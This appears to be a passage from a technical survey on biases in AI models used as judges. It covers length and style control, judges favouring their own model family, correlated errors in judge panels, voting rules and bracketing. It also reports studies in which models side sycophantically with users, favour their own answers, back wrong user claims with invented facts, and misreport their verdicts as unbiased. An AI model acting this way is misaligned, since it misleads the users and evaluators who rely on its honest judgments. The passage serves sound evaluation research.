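Raw length may be the wrong variable to control for. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini always preferred the one of two equally good answers that had an authoritative-sounding but empty elaboration, but it penalized obvious filler. A regression on length would treat both kinds of added text alike, so the study records whether an answer contains elaboration. That works in an experiment where the researchers added the elaboration themselves, but in ordinary answers someone would have to decide which elaborations are empty.

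The effect of length can also reverse within one set of comparisons. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) used a judge to compare a newly trained model's reasoning with another model's. When the new model's reasoning was much longer, it won 20.0% of the comparisons in which both models reached the right answer and 96.2% of those in which both were wrong. The extra length seemed to be rambling when both models were right and real effort when both were wrong. A single φ would average these opposite effects and correct both groups wrongly.

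Length control has since grown into style control, which adjusts for several features of presentation at once. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies it to people's votes on a French chatbot-comparison site. It starts with a Bradley–Terry model, which predicts each vote from the difference between two chatbots' strengths, and adds differences in formatting, length and variety of vocabulary. The strength left after these adjustments still contains any style the researchers didn't measure, and may lack some of the quality that came with the style they did, so the study warns against treating it as "pure skill".

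*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) checked several AlpacaEval results using the raw win rate and two length-controlled win rates. All three judges preferred Qwen3-Next-80B to the larger Qwen3-235B under every method, so Next-80B's longer answers can't explain its lead. With Claude Haiku as the judge, the choice of length control changed the winner between Flash and Flash-Lite. Flash-Lite won when the study used only answers of similar length, but Flash won when the study controlled for length with a regression.

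Reporting both the raw and the length-controlled result is therefore more informative than reporting only one. If the same system wins both ways, length probably didn't decide the comparison. If the winner changes, someone has to read a sample of the longer answers and decide whether the extra text is useful. The tester should also estimate φ for the judge, since some judges favor shorter answers. A judge trained to ignore length still needs this check, because *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that such training can produce a preference for short wrong answers.

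### The argument from a rival judge

The model that judged AlpacaEval also wrote the baseline answers, so every other model was compared with the judge's own work. Some testers see an advantage in using a competitor as the judge. In *Why We Let a Rival Model Grade Our AI Benchmark*, Jiménez describes how the web-analytics company Sealmetrics chose OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for its assistant and had a losing candidate, Qwen3-235B, grade the winner's answers for usefulness, clarity and precision. The average score was about 4.9 out of 5. Jiménez argues that any remaining bias would have worked against the winner, so this score is stronger evidence than a 5.0 from a judge biased in the winner's favor.

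This resembles the earlier case of a fail from a lenient judge, where a verdict against the bias was stronger evidence. The reasoning holds only if the judge actually has a family preference, that preference favors the loser, and no other bias favors the winner by as much.

Even when all three hold, a single verdict gains little. Suppose again that a judge's preference u is 0.4 if A is better and −0.4 if B is. A neutral judge's vote for A is then 1.49 to 1 evidence that A is better. If the judge leans toward B by 0.3, about the size of the family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured, its vote for A counts 1.58 to 1. If it has an undetected lean toward A of the same size, the vote counts 1.41 to 1. In this model, no lean toward B can raise the weight above 2.23 to 1, the combined weight of two neutral votes for A. This limit comes from the logistic curve, and the normal curves in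 the earlier threshold example don't have one.

The argument matters more for an average over many verdicts. If a judge picks A in 55% of comparisons and leans toward B by 0.3 in log-odds, a neutral judge would pick A about 62% of the time, so 55% is a lower bound on A's win rate. If the judge leans toward A by the same amount, a neutral judge would pick A 48% of the time, and B is the better system. Interpreting the average therefore requires measuring the direction of the family preference.

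### How a double difference separates favoritism from quality

A judge that often picks its own answers may do so because they are better. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked those answers first overall. Qwen 3.8 27B placed its own above only 18.8%. Both models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, although win rates alone would suggest extreme bias in Opus and none in Qwen.

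Comparing the judge's score for its own work with other judges' scores for the same work holds quality fixed, but confuses favoritism with severity. *K-Bench*, which tests models on scientists' real requests, avoids both problems by subtracting twice:

self-preference = (judge's score for itself − judge's average score for the others) − (peers' score for that model − peers' average score for the others)

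The judge's general severity cancels within the first bracket. Subtracting the second bracket removes the effect of the model's quality, because the peers also score better work higher.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the three judges in K-Bench, was easier on its own work than on that of the other eight models. It scored those models about 1.0 point lower than the other two judges did, on average, but scored itself only about 0.2 points lower (7.9 out of 10, against their 8.1). The difference between these two gaps, called the double difference, was +0.83. For Grok 4.5, another judge that was also a contestant, it was only +0.11.

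Pairwise comparisons need only one explicit subtraction, because every judge awards the same total number of wins. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, each judge's win shares for the four families had to average 50%, so severity can't differ between judges. The table gives each family's share of wins, counting flips as half a win, with differences calculated before rounding. No judge compared its own answers, but each compared answers from a model of a different size in its family.

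| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Support from the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 |

Qwen and Yi have the same preference for their own families once the candidate family is held fixed. If we instead compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen would appear to favor its own family by 16 points and Yi would appear to have no preference, mostly because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's were the weakest.

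A double difference can't distinguish favoritism from honest disagreement about what makes an answer good. In K-Bench, Sol ranked its sibling, GPT-5.6 Luna, second of nine models, while both other judges ranked it fourth. The two siblings also had the lowest rates of claims that went beyond the evidence, at 6% and 10% of assessments, compared with 33% for Claude Opus 5. If Sol penalizes such claims more heavily than the other judges do, it will favor Luna even without recognizing Luna's answers. K-Bench can't separate these explanations, and it treats Luna's overall rank as its least trustworthy result.

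Human verdicts are a better reference than other AI judges. Awuni and colleagues added the consensus of two human annotators to their regression for the pairs that had one. The family preference barely changed, from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds, so the quality of the answers, as the annotators judged it, doesn't explain the preference. But the annotators agreed on only about two-thirds of the items, so they may have missed smaller differences in quality.

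### Whether judges favor their own models

Żatuchin's reanalysis found no clear preference among models for their own text. Five models each wrote three sets of descriptions, one each for products, papers and films. For each of the 15 sets, the reanalysis compared how often the writer chose the descriptions with how often the other four models did. After adjusting for each writer's overall appeal to the judges and each judge's general liking for AI-written text, the own-model premium was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The writer chose its own descriptions more often than any other model did in only four of the 15 sets.

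The design had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 5 points, so a large one is unlikely in that setting. The models did share a strong preference, and all five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the result bears on its business. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and they always chose between AI and human text rather than between two models' texts.

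In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 newer judges and found that eight favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed little preference either way. They compared answers that GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. For each judge, they counted how often it picked its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it picked a preselected answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

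LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest preference for itself, picking its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference against itself, picking its own answer in 19% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42%. A gap near zero doesn't always mean that a judge is fair. Llama 3.2 3B picked its own answer in both orders in only 0.7% of pairs, the same as its baseline, because nearly all its verdicts flipped when the order changed.

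"Equal quality" in that study means equal according to GPT-5 Chat and Gemini, so a judge with different standards could look biased for or against itself. This may partly explain why the study's results differ from the medical results, in which all eight judges favored their own answers. Ansari and colleagues found that, on average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

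These shifts aren't fully comparable between judges. The other judges already put Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2.0 on average, so its shift of 0.97 was nearly the largest possible. The physicians' review of the answers was also incomplete, so the results show that the AI judges disagreed, but not which were right.

Preferences can also change between versions of a model. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored its own answers, while Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no such preference. The GPT models also favored their own answers, and Llama 3 8B favored other models' answers.

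### Familiar text and labels

Part of the family preference seems to come from familiarity. Awuni and colleagues found that each word or word fragment was, on average, about twice as probable to the judge when the text came from the judge's own family. Adding predictability to their regression reduced the family effect by 61%. Predictability may not cause the preference, though, since a shared standard for good answers could make text both more predictable and more highly rated.

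An experiment that used no model-written text found almost no self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each picked 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rated their own and one another's selections without knowing which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than others' on a seven-point scale, but most other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. After controlling for selection quality and each judge's severity, and excluding two judges whose scores barely varied, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

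The judges had not preferred their own selections, but they did prefer selections labeled as their own. They scored a selection 0.43 points higher when the prompt called it theirs than when it attributed the same selection to another language model, regardless of who had made it. Some judges responded mainly to one of the labels. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labeled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labeled as another model's.

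In the medical study, by contrast, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, when Ansari and colleagues showed the real name of the model that wrote each answer. Chae and colleagues told the judge that the work was its own, which may have a stronger effect than showing its name among eight. Hiding authorship is sensible because it guards against label effects, but most of the self-preference in the medical study remains when names are hidden.

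A model can also prefer its own text because it agrees with what the text says. Żatuchin applied the same analysis to an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which models answered questions using either a retrieved passage or one written by a model. The own-model premium was 14.8 points, but a passage written by the same model tends to repeat what that model already believes. For a judge of factual answers, this kind of agreement is more dangerous than a preference for a familiar style, because the judge may accept the same mistakes its own model makes.

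### Choosing a judge for a comparison between families

The simplest protection against family preference is to compare outputs from the same model. The two systems in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* differed in how they looked up documents, but GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers and judged them, so a preference for GPT-5.1's writing was unlikely to favor either system.

If the systems use different models, a judge from neither family is the natural choice. *CoEval* (2026) uses a panel of judges and drops any that share a developer with the model being scored. This removes family preference from that model's own score, but models may then be scored by different panels, and differences in the judges' severity no longer cancel when the scores are compared.

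On K-Bench, Sol leads Claude Opus 5 by about 0.4 points when all three judges' scores count. Dropping Sol's scores only for its own work widens its lead to about 0.5, because Sol still grades Opus, and does so severely. Dropping Sol's scores for both models puts Opus ahead by about 0.1. The same judges should therefore score both systems, and any judge related to either system should be excluded for both.

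When the only available judge is a rival model, its verdict can serve as a bound if tests on similar tasks show that it favors its own family. Sealmetrics' choice of Qwen as judge has some support, since both versions of Qwen3-235B that Yang, Hu and colleagues tested favored their own answers, by 9 and 12 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have favored the winner if it had been the judge. But the score of 4.9 is hard to interpret without the scores Qwen gave the other candidates, because a lenient judge might have given them all 4.9.

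A rival judge may also share a preference that benefits the winner. Among Żatuchin's five judges, the preference for GPT-4's product descriptions was far larger than any judge's preference for its own model, so a rival's verdict for GPT-4 would have been weak evidence of quality. The winner's style therefore needs checking too. If the winning answers are longer or more elaborate, the rival's preference of a few points for its own family may not offset that advantage.

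## Combining judges that share a bias or have opposite ones

Someone who doubts a single judge can have several judges evaluate the same items and take the majority verdict. This helps if each judge is usually right about both good and bad items, but lenient judges are not usually right about bad ones.

### Why a majority of lenient judges misses more

Suppose three judges grade every item independently, each with the error rates of the lenient judge in the earlier examples (a q1 of 96% and a q0 of 25%). The majority passes a bad item if all three judges pass it or exactly two do:

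0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.42 + 0.42 = 84%

One judge passes 75% of bad items. A majority vote of five judges passes 90% of them, and a majority vote of nine passes 95%. Voting helps on good items, where a majority of three judges wrongly fails only 0.5%, compared with 4% for one judge.

If 92.5% of items are good, the three-judge majority judges 93.2% of all items correctly, up from 90.7% for one judge. But J falls from 0.21 to 0.15. The majority passes 98.4% of items, so it overestimates the share of good items by 5.9 points, compared with 1.9 points for a single judge.

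The usual argument for majority voting is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, under which, if independent voters are each right more than half of the time, their majority verdict becomes more reliable as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, explain that one answer is often easier to recognize than the other, so voters should meet this condition whichever answer is correct. The lenient judge is right more than half of the time overall and on good items, but not on bad ones. Goodin and Estlund, in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, point out that when voters are right less than half of the time, the majority verdict of a large group is virtually certain to be wrong.

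Majority voting also gives a lenient judge's pass and fail equal weight, although the fail is stronger evidence. Two passes and one fail from these judges favor "bad" by 3.8 to 1, yet a majority vote passes the item.

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) reports that majority voting amplified a shared bias in a real panel of judges. The judges checked claims against evidence that partly supported and partly contradicted them. A single judge wrongly picked a side on 84.0% of these claims, and a majority vote of three judges did so on 88.7%. The error was partly forced, because the judges had no "conflicting" option in this test. Voting did not amplify the bias on a second dataset.

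### How correlated errors shrink a panel

Real judges don't err independently. The correlation between two judges' errors is 0 if one judge's mistakes give no information about the other's, and 1 if they always err on the same items. The table shows how correlation affects the majority verdict of three lenient judges. It assumes that all three give the same verdict for a common reason on some share of good items and the same share of bad ones, and that they err independently on the rest. The correlation then equals that share.

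| Panel | Good items wrongly failed | Bad items wrongly passed | Fail favors "bad" by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 4.0% | 75.0% | 6.3 to 1 |
| Three, correlation 0 | 0.5% | 84.4% | 33 to 1 |
| Three, correlation 0.4 | 1.9% | 80.6% | 10 to 1 |
| Three, correlation 0.7 | 2.9% | 77.8% | 7.5 to 1 |
| Three, correlation 0.95 | 3.8% | 75.5% | 6.4 to 1 |

At a correlation of 0.7, the panel loses 70% of its gain on good items and still passes slightly more bad items than one judge would.

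Repeated votes from the same model have some of the most highly correlated errors. Yang and colleagues sampled each judge several times, with some randomness in its output, on the misleading comparisons in LLMBar. The errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. For the smallest Qwen3 model, accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than independent judges would have.

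A common summary of a panel is its effective number of votes, where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

If the average correlation between judges is ρ, they can't be worth more than 1/ρ independent votes, however many are added. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using the majority of 100 human labels as the truth. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would have all been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

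A shared bias can by itself make judges' errors correlate. If 92.5% of items are good, the errors of judges with the lenient judge's error rates have a correlation of about 0.41 over the whole set, even if the judges err independently within the good items and within the bad ones, because they all err often on the bad items. Measuring the correlation separately for good and bad items is therefore more informative. Kohli allowed for this effect by simulating independent judges with the same error rates as the real ones for each correct answer and level of difficulty. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, but the real panel only 72%.

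More accurate judges can have more strongly correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open-weight models, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of a set of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

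Even a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared language models with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. No jury of these judges was clearly more accurate than its best member. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of these errors may be defensible, since human raters had disagreed on 62 of the 72 confident Jev errors on items with several raters.

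Kohli's panel was 0.2 points more accurate than its best member on one dataset and 2.5 and 6.5 points less accurate on two others. However, in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, the panel beat every single judge, even though its 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The average correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

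Adding weaker judges to gain independence can help or hurt. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the effective number of votes on one dataset rose from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three most accurate judges alone reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, where the frontier judges were less accurate, the mixed panel did best.

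A low average correlation doesn't make a panel safe either, because a few judges may still fail together. To simulate this, Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct label on pairs where the judges with the strongest position bias had supported the rejected answer. As the share of reversed labels rose to 20%, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The panel seemed to be worth 6.0 votes instead of 3.4, although its majorities had become less reliable.

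Correlated votes also make confidence intervals too narrow if each vote counts as a separate observation. Ten judges who each rate the same 100 items produce 1,000 votes, but there are still only 100 items. In up to 28% of the samples that Hossain and colleagues drew, a test on the votes found a significant difference that a test on the items did not. It is safer to combine the votes on each item first and treat each item as one observation.

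A better voting rule can only partly make up for errors that judges share. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves that majority voting can do worse than the best possible rule when judges share hidden causes of error. But the established alternatives that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and a panel of independent judges, even when they could use the correct answers.

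### Letting a minority fail an item

Those alternatives aimed at overall accuracy. If the main problem is leniency, a simpler change is to require fewer votes to fail an item. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that the best rule for independent voters may require more or less than half of the votes when the two answers aren't symmetric. If any one of three independent lenient judges could fail an item, the panel would catch 58% of the bad items and wrongly fail 12% of the good ones. J would be 0.46, three times its value under majority voting.

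Jain and colleagues tested this idea, which they call a minority veto, on their 14 judges of programming feedback. An item failed if at least four judges objected. The veto's q0 was 30.9%, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and its q1 was still 95.5%. After repairs to missing grades, the largest error in any model's estimated share of valid feedback was 2.8 points, compared with 4.8 points for majority voting.

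Missing grades also affected the veto less than the majority rule. The majority rule required eight explicit passes, so a missing grade had the same effect as a fail, and the rule's largest error before the repairs was 14.8 points. The veto counted only explicit objections, and the repairs hardly changed its results.

Jain and colleagues needed human labels to choose four as the threshold. They compared thresholds against the labels for six models and picked the one with the smallest maximum error, so the 2.8-point error is probably optimistic for new data. The threshold also suits a particular mix of valid and invalid feedback. With the veto's q1 and q0, the break-even rate is about 94%, close to the true rates of five of the six models. If only half of the feedback had been valid, a panel with the same error rates would have passed 82% of it.

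All 14 judges missed the same 26% of invalid feedback, whereas if each had independently missed 75%, only about 2% would have been missed by all of them. No veto can catch items that every judge missed, so lowering the threshold to a single objection would catch at most 74% of the invalid feedback, and it would wrongly reject far more valid feedback.

A veto, which fails an item if any one judge objects, is also vulnerable to judges that invent objections. Suppose three otherwise lenient judges each wrongly fail 13.6% of good items, as in the earlier example of invented fails. If their errors are independent, the veto fails 36% of good items.

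### Bracketing the true rate with opposed judges

Judges with opposite biases can be more useful for bracketing the true rate than for voting. Bracketing uses a lenient judge's pass rate as the upper limit on the true rate and a strict judge's as the lower limit. If both judges have a J above 0, the break-even rule explained earlier implies that the upper limit holds when the true rate is at or below the lenient judge's break-even rate, and the lower limit holds when the true rate is at or above the strict judge's.

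At the error rates that Sun and colleagues measured on their full set of computer-use runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a break-even rate of 88.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5 has one of 40.1%. The table shows the rate each judge would produce at three true rates.

| True rate | Haiku (strict) | Sonnet (lenient) | Does the bracket contain the true rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33.2% | 43.0% | No, both are too high |
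| 70% | 60.5% | 74.2% | Yes |
| 95% | 77.5% | 93.6% | No, both are too low |

As with a single judge, the bracket can be checked from the verdicts alone if the break-even rates are known. The upper limit holds if Sonnet passes no more than 88.7% of items, and the lower limit holds if Haiku passes at least 40.1%. Haiku passes less than 40.1% in the first row, and Sonnet passes more than 88.7% in the last row.

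Knowing only that one judge is lenient and the other strict is never enough to set both an upper and a lower limit. Without the break-even rates, the lenient judge's average would have to be below 50% to serve as the upper limit, and the strict judge's average would have to be above 50% to serve as the lower limit, which would put the lower limit above the upper one. The tester needs some evidence about the ratio between each judge's two error rates.

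Bracketing doesn't require independent errors, because each end depends on only one judge. It can also remain valid when the judges' accuracy changes enough to make a correction wrong. On the hard cases in the same study, both judges were much less accurate, but their break-even rates were 85.4% and 40.4%, almost the same as before. At a true rate of 50%, the bracket would widen from 47–59% on the full set to 42–73% on the hard set, and would contain the true rate both times.

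Averaging the estimates from the two judges, Sonnet and Haiku, gives the right answer only when the true rate is about 60%. At a true rate of 95%, the average would be 85.5%.

Epidemiologists use similar reasoning when they compare studies with different weaknesses, a practice called triangulation. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, argue that agreement between methods is especially convincing when their main biases would push the results in opposite directions. If one judge favors system A's family, another favors system B's, and both prefer A, family preference probably doesn't explain A's lead. But a shared bias, such as a preference for elaborate answers, still could.

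### Why it helps to know which judge gave each verdict

Many panels keep only the number of votes for each item, which discards information. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of this loss on the 1,000 chatbot responses described earlier. Experts had judged 65% of the responses toxic, and three judges labeled each one. The table gives the range for the toxic share implied by each judge's error rates when those rates are treated as minimums.

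| Judge | Share flagged | Toxic responses flagged | Other responses left unflagged | Range for the toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 79.5% | 87.1% | 49.7% to 70.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 66.2% | 84.9% | 39.1% to 73.0% |
| Claude 2 | 27.2% | 34.5% | 86.3% | 15.6% to 78.9% |
| Vote count only | 43.9% (average) | 60.1% (average) | 86.1% (average) | 34.8% to 73.1% |

If the tester has each judge's verdicts separately, the true share must lie in all three judges' ranges, which leaves 49.7% to 70.7%. If the tester has only the vote count, they must use the average flag rate and error rates. The range is then nearly twice as wide, because Claude 2's weak verdicts count as much as GPT-4's.

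Counting votes also treats very different patterns of agreement as the same. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo both flagged 25.0% of responses that Claude 2 did not. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 both flagged only 1.0% that GPT-4 did not. Both patterns count as two votes, although GPT-4, the most accurate judge, flagged the responses only in the first.

In this example, the whole gain came from knowing each judge's own flag rate and error rates. When Chen and colleagues also used the full pattern of agreement, the range stayed the same. Adding the two weaker judges to GPT-4 did not narrow the range either. The pattern can add information if a tester has labels for the pattern itself and so knows, for example, how often a response that both GPT-4 models flag is really toxic.

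A simple way to bracket the share of toxic responses is to take the share that all three judges flagged as the lower limit and the share that at least one flagged as the upper limit. This gives 18.5% to 65.2%, which barely contains the true 65.0%. None of the judges flagged 14.2% of the toxic responses, so the upper limit is not safe by itself. It held here only because the harmless responses that were flagged slightly outnumbered the toxic responses that were not.

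For a larger set of 28,194 responses, only the vote counts remained. Applying the same average error rates to them gives a toxic share between 55.4% and 100%. Without each judge's separate verdicts, Chen and colleagues couldn't use GPT-4's better accuracy to look for a tighter upper limit.

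## Removing the bias at its source, and the danger of overcorrection

Bounds and corrections change what people conclude from a judge's verdicts, not the judge itself. The alternative is to stop the bias before it reaches the verdict, by hiding the cue that triggers it, telling the judge about the bias, or retraining the judge. Unlike bounds and corrections, these methods can raise J, the judge's ability to tell good items from bad. They can also leave J unchanged and push the errors in the opposite direction.

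### Withholding the cue

A judge can't favor the user's side of a dispute if it doesn't know which side that is. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this on 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about cleaning up after cooking. The model read both parties' full accounts and said whom it sided with. Each account appeared unchanged as "my side" in some prompts and "their side" in others.

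Moving the "my side" label from one party to the other shifted GPT-4.1's log-odds by 9.34 on average, and those of the small model Qwen2.5 7B by 16.10. With a shift of 9.34, GPT-4.1 sides with the user about 99% of the time in a dispute it would otherwise be undecided about, whichever party the user is.

Christian and Mazor then replaced the labels with neutral ones, such as "Person D" and "Person Q", and gave the dispute to a fresh copy of the model. They showed the copy's answer to the original model, which still knew who the user was. This left much less bias than any instruction did, but some remained. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when the copy favored the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor interpret the remaining bias as a sign that the sycophancy is partly knowing, because the model had been given an unbiased answer. Someone who only wants a fair verdict can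 use the copy's answer directly.

Blinding also has to remove the cue completely. In a related test of race and gender bias, GPT-4.1 could write its own requests to a blinded copy of itself. When told to ignore race and gender, it never stated either one in those requests, but it left gendered pronouns in a third of them. It is safer to have a person or a simple program prepare and check the blinded version.

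Blinding works best for cues that are separate from the work. A tester can hide a user's opinion or an author's name, but can't hide an answer's length without changing the answer. Hiding a cue also discards any evidence in it, such as the opinion of a user who has run the program.

### Telling the judge about its bias

Instructing the judge takes less work than blinding it, but the cue stays in its input. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic or biased in the user's favor, the average shift went from 9.34 toward the user to 5.94 against the user. In an otherwise even dispute, the model would now side with the user only about 5% of the time. Telling it to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know, left a bias of 2.5 to 6.6 toward the user. Qwen's bias stayed above 11 under every instruction.

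An instruction can reduce the average bias but make individual verdicts worse. In the race and gender test, the models made yes-or-no decisions about people in 65 scenarios, such as whether to approve a loan. Christian and Mazor compared each decision with the one the model made when the description left out race and gender. The instructions partly reduced the average differences between groups, but they moved individual decisions further from those made without race and gender. For GPT-4.1, the average distance in log-odds was 3.85 with no instruction, 4.64 with an instruction to ignore race and gender, and 9.24 with an instruction to answer as if they were unknown.

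In one scenario about a scholarship, that last instruction turned a lean of 0.67 toward male applicants into a lean of 1.95 against them. Telling the models to ignore race and gender also made both more likely to answer yes in general.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, got better results from instructions. They tested three judges on seven biases, with 500 items per bias. In one condition, the prompt warned the judge about the bias. In another, the judge gave a verdict, considered whether the bias had influenced it, and decided again. This self-critique improved results in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. Warnings improved 13 and worsened seven, by at most 1.8 points.

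Warnings worked best against false authority, where the wrong answer came with invented citations and scholarly language. They raised the accuracy of Gemma 4 26B from 51% to 75%, while self-critique raised it only to 66%. Of the 106 such items that Claude Opus 4.6 initially got wrong, a warning fixed 62 and self-critique fixed 28. In its critiques, Claude typically wrote that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still called its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

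Yin and colleagues also tried an external bias detector, a separate model that reviews a verdict and explains to the judge why it may be biased. Yang, Bao and colleagues introduced this detector in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* and found that it made older judges more consistent when the order of the answers changed. GPT-4o's consistency, for example, rose from 54% to 61%. In Yin and colleagues' tests, the detector made all three newer judges less consistent, and Gemma's consistency fell from 84% to 60%.

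The detector's training had covered position bias, so an unfamiliar bias can't explain the drop. The two studies define consistency differently, since Yang, Bao and colleagues count only pairs that the judge gets right in both orders. The newer judges were also fairly consistent from the start, so the detector had more consistent verdicts to disrupt. A tester should therefore check such a tool on the judge that will use it.

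### Accuracy gains that can hide a reversed bias

Except in the order test, Yin and colleagues always attached the misleading cue to the wrong answer. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would therefore get a perfect score on their authority test. Gemma's rise from 51% to 75% could mean that the warning either removed the bias or reversed it. The last two columns of this table are hypothetical.

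| | Citation on the wrong answer (measured) | Citation on the right answer, if the warning removed the bias | Citation on the right answer, if the warning reversed the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 51% | 90% | 75% |
| After the warning | 75% | 75% | 51% |

In the middle column, the judge is equally accurate wherever the citation appears. In the last column, it is as biased against citations as it used to be in favor of them. Only a test that attaches the citation to the right answer in some items can distinguish these two outcomes.

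This kind of reversal has occurred in a bias detector. Yang, Bao and colleagues trained a simpler version of their detector that labeled verdicts as biased or unbiased without giving reasons. It did well on the usual test, in which the longer answer was always wrong, but its accuracy fell to zero on a new set in which the longer answer was always right. It had apparently learned to label any verdict for a longer answer as biased. The full version, trained on written explanations, remained accurate.

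### Fixes that help on one test and hurt on another

Soumik compared several ways of reducing bias in the same five judges. The most successful method on MT-Bench combined a detailed rubric with step-by-step reasoning, then repeated the comparison with the answers in the opposite order and recorded a tie if the verdicts disagreed. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences from 58.0% to 69.5%. But Claude's preference for answers with headings and bullet points rose from 0.68 to 0.73, so the improvement didn't come from removing that bias.

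The same procedure raised Llama 3.3 70B's agreement by 4.5 points on MT-Bench but lowered it from 66.5% to 53.5% on LLMBar, the set of deliberately misleading comparisons. Swapping the order without the other changes also lowered agreement on LLMBar, by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1 for GPT-4o and 6.5 for Llama.

One answer is always better in LLMBar, so a tie always counts as a mistake. When a judge's verdict depends on the order of the answers, a single verdict still has some chance of being right, but swapping the order replaces it with a tie. The scores are therefore lower because the judges left more pairs undecided, not because swapping made them more biased. Undecided pairs matter if the tester needs a winner for every pair.

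Step-by-step reasoning can also affect different judges in opposite ways. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions that came with a user's wrong suggestion. Among questions that each model had answered correctly without the suggestion, reasoning first reduced the share of answers that switched to the suggestion from 38% to 8% for Qwen2.5 7B, but raised it from 8% to 17% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

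Reasoning reduced sycophancy in most of the tests, but it could make the remaining cases harder to spot. Some models supported the user's wrong answer with calculation errors or invented facts, and on questions of opinion they gave one-sided arguments. A reader who sees only the finished argument may mistake it for an independent judgment.

### Training a judge to resist the user

Developers can also retrain a model on examples in which it disagrees with users' false claims. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this also makes models reject true claims. It uses 1,000 questions that the models had answered wrongly and adds a user's hesitant suggestion of the right answer to each. After this kind of training, Mistral 7B accepted only 27% of the correct suggestions, Llama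 2 7B accepted 35%, and Qwen2.5 7B accepted 47%.

The study doesn't report how often the same models accepted correct suggestions before any treatment, so the size of the drop is unknown. With only a prompt to reason step by step, however, the models accepted 61% to 75% of correct suggestions. If a judge has had this kind of training, its refusal to change a verdict is weak evidence that the user's objection was wrong.

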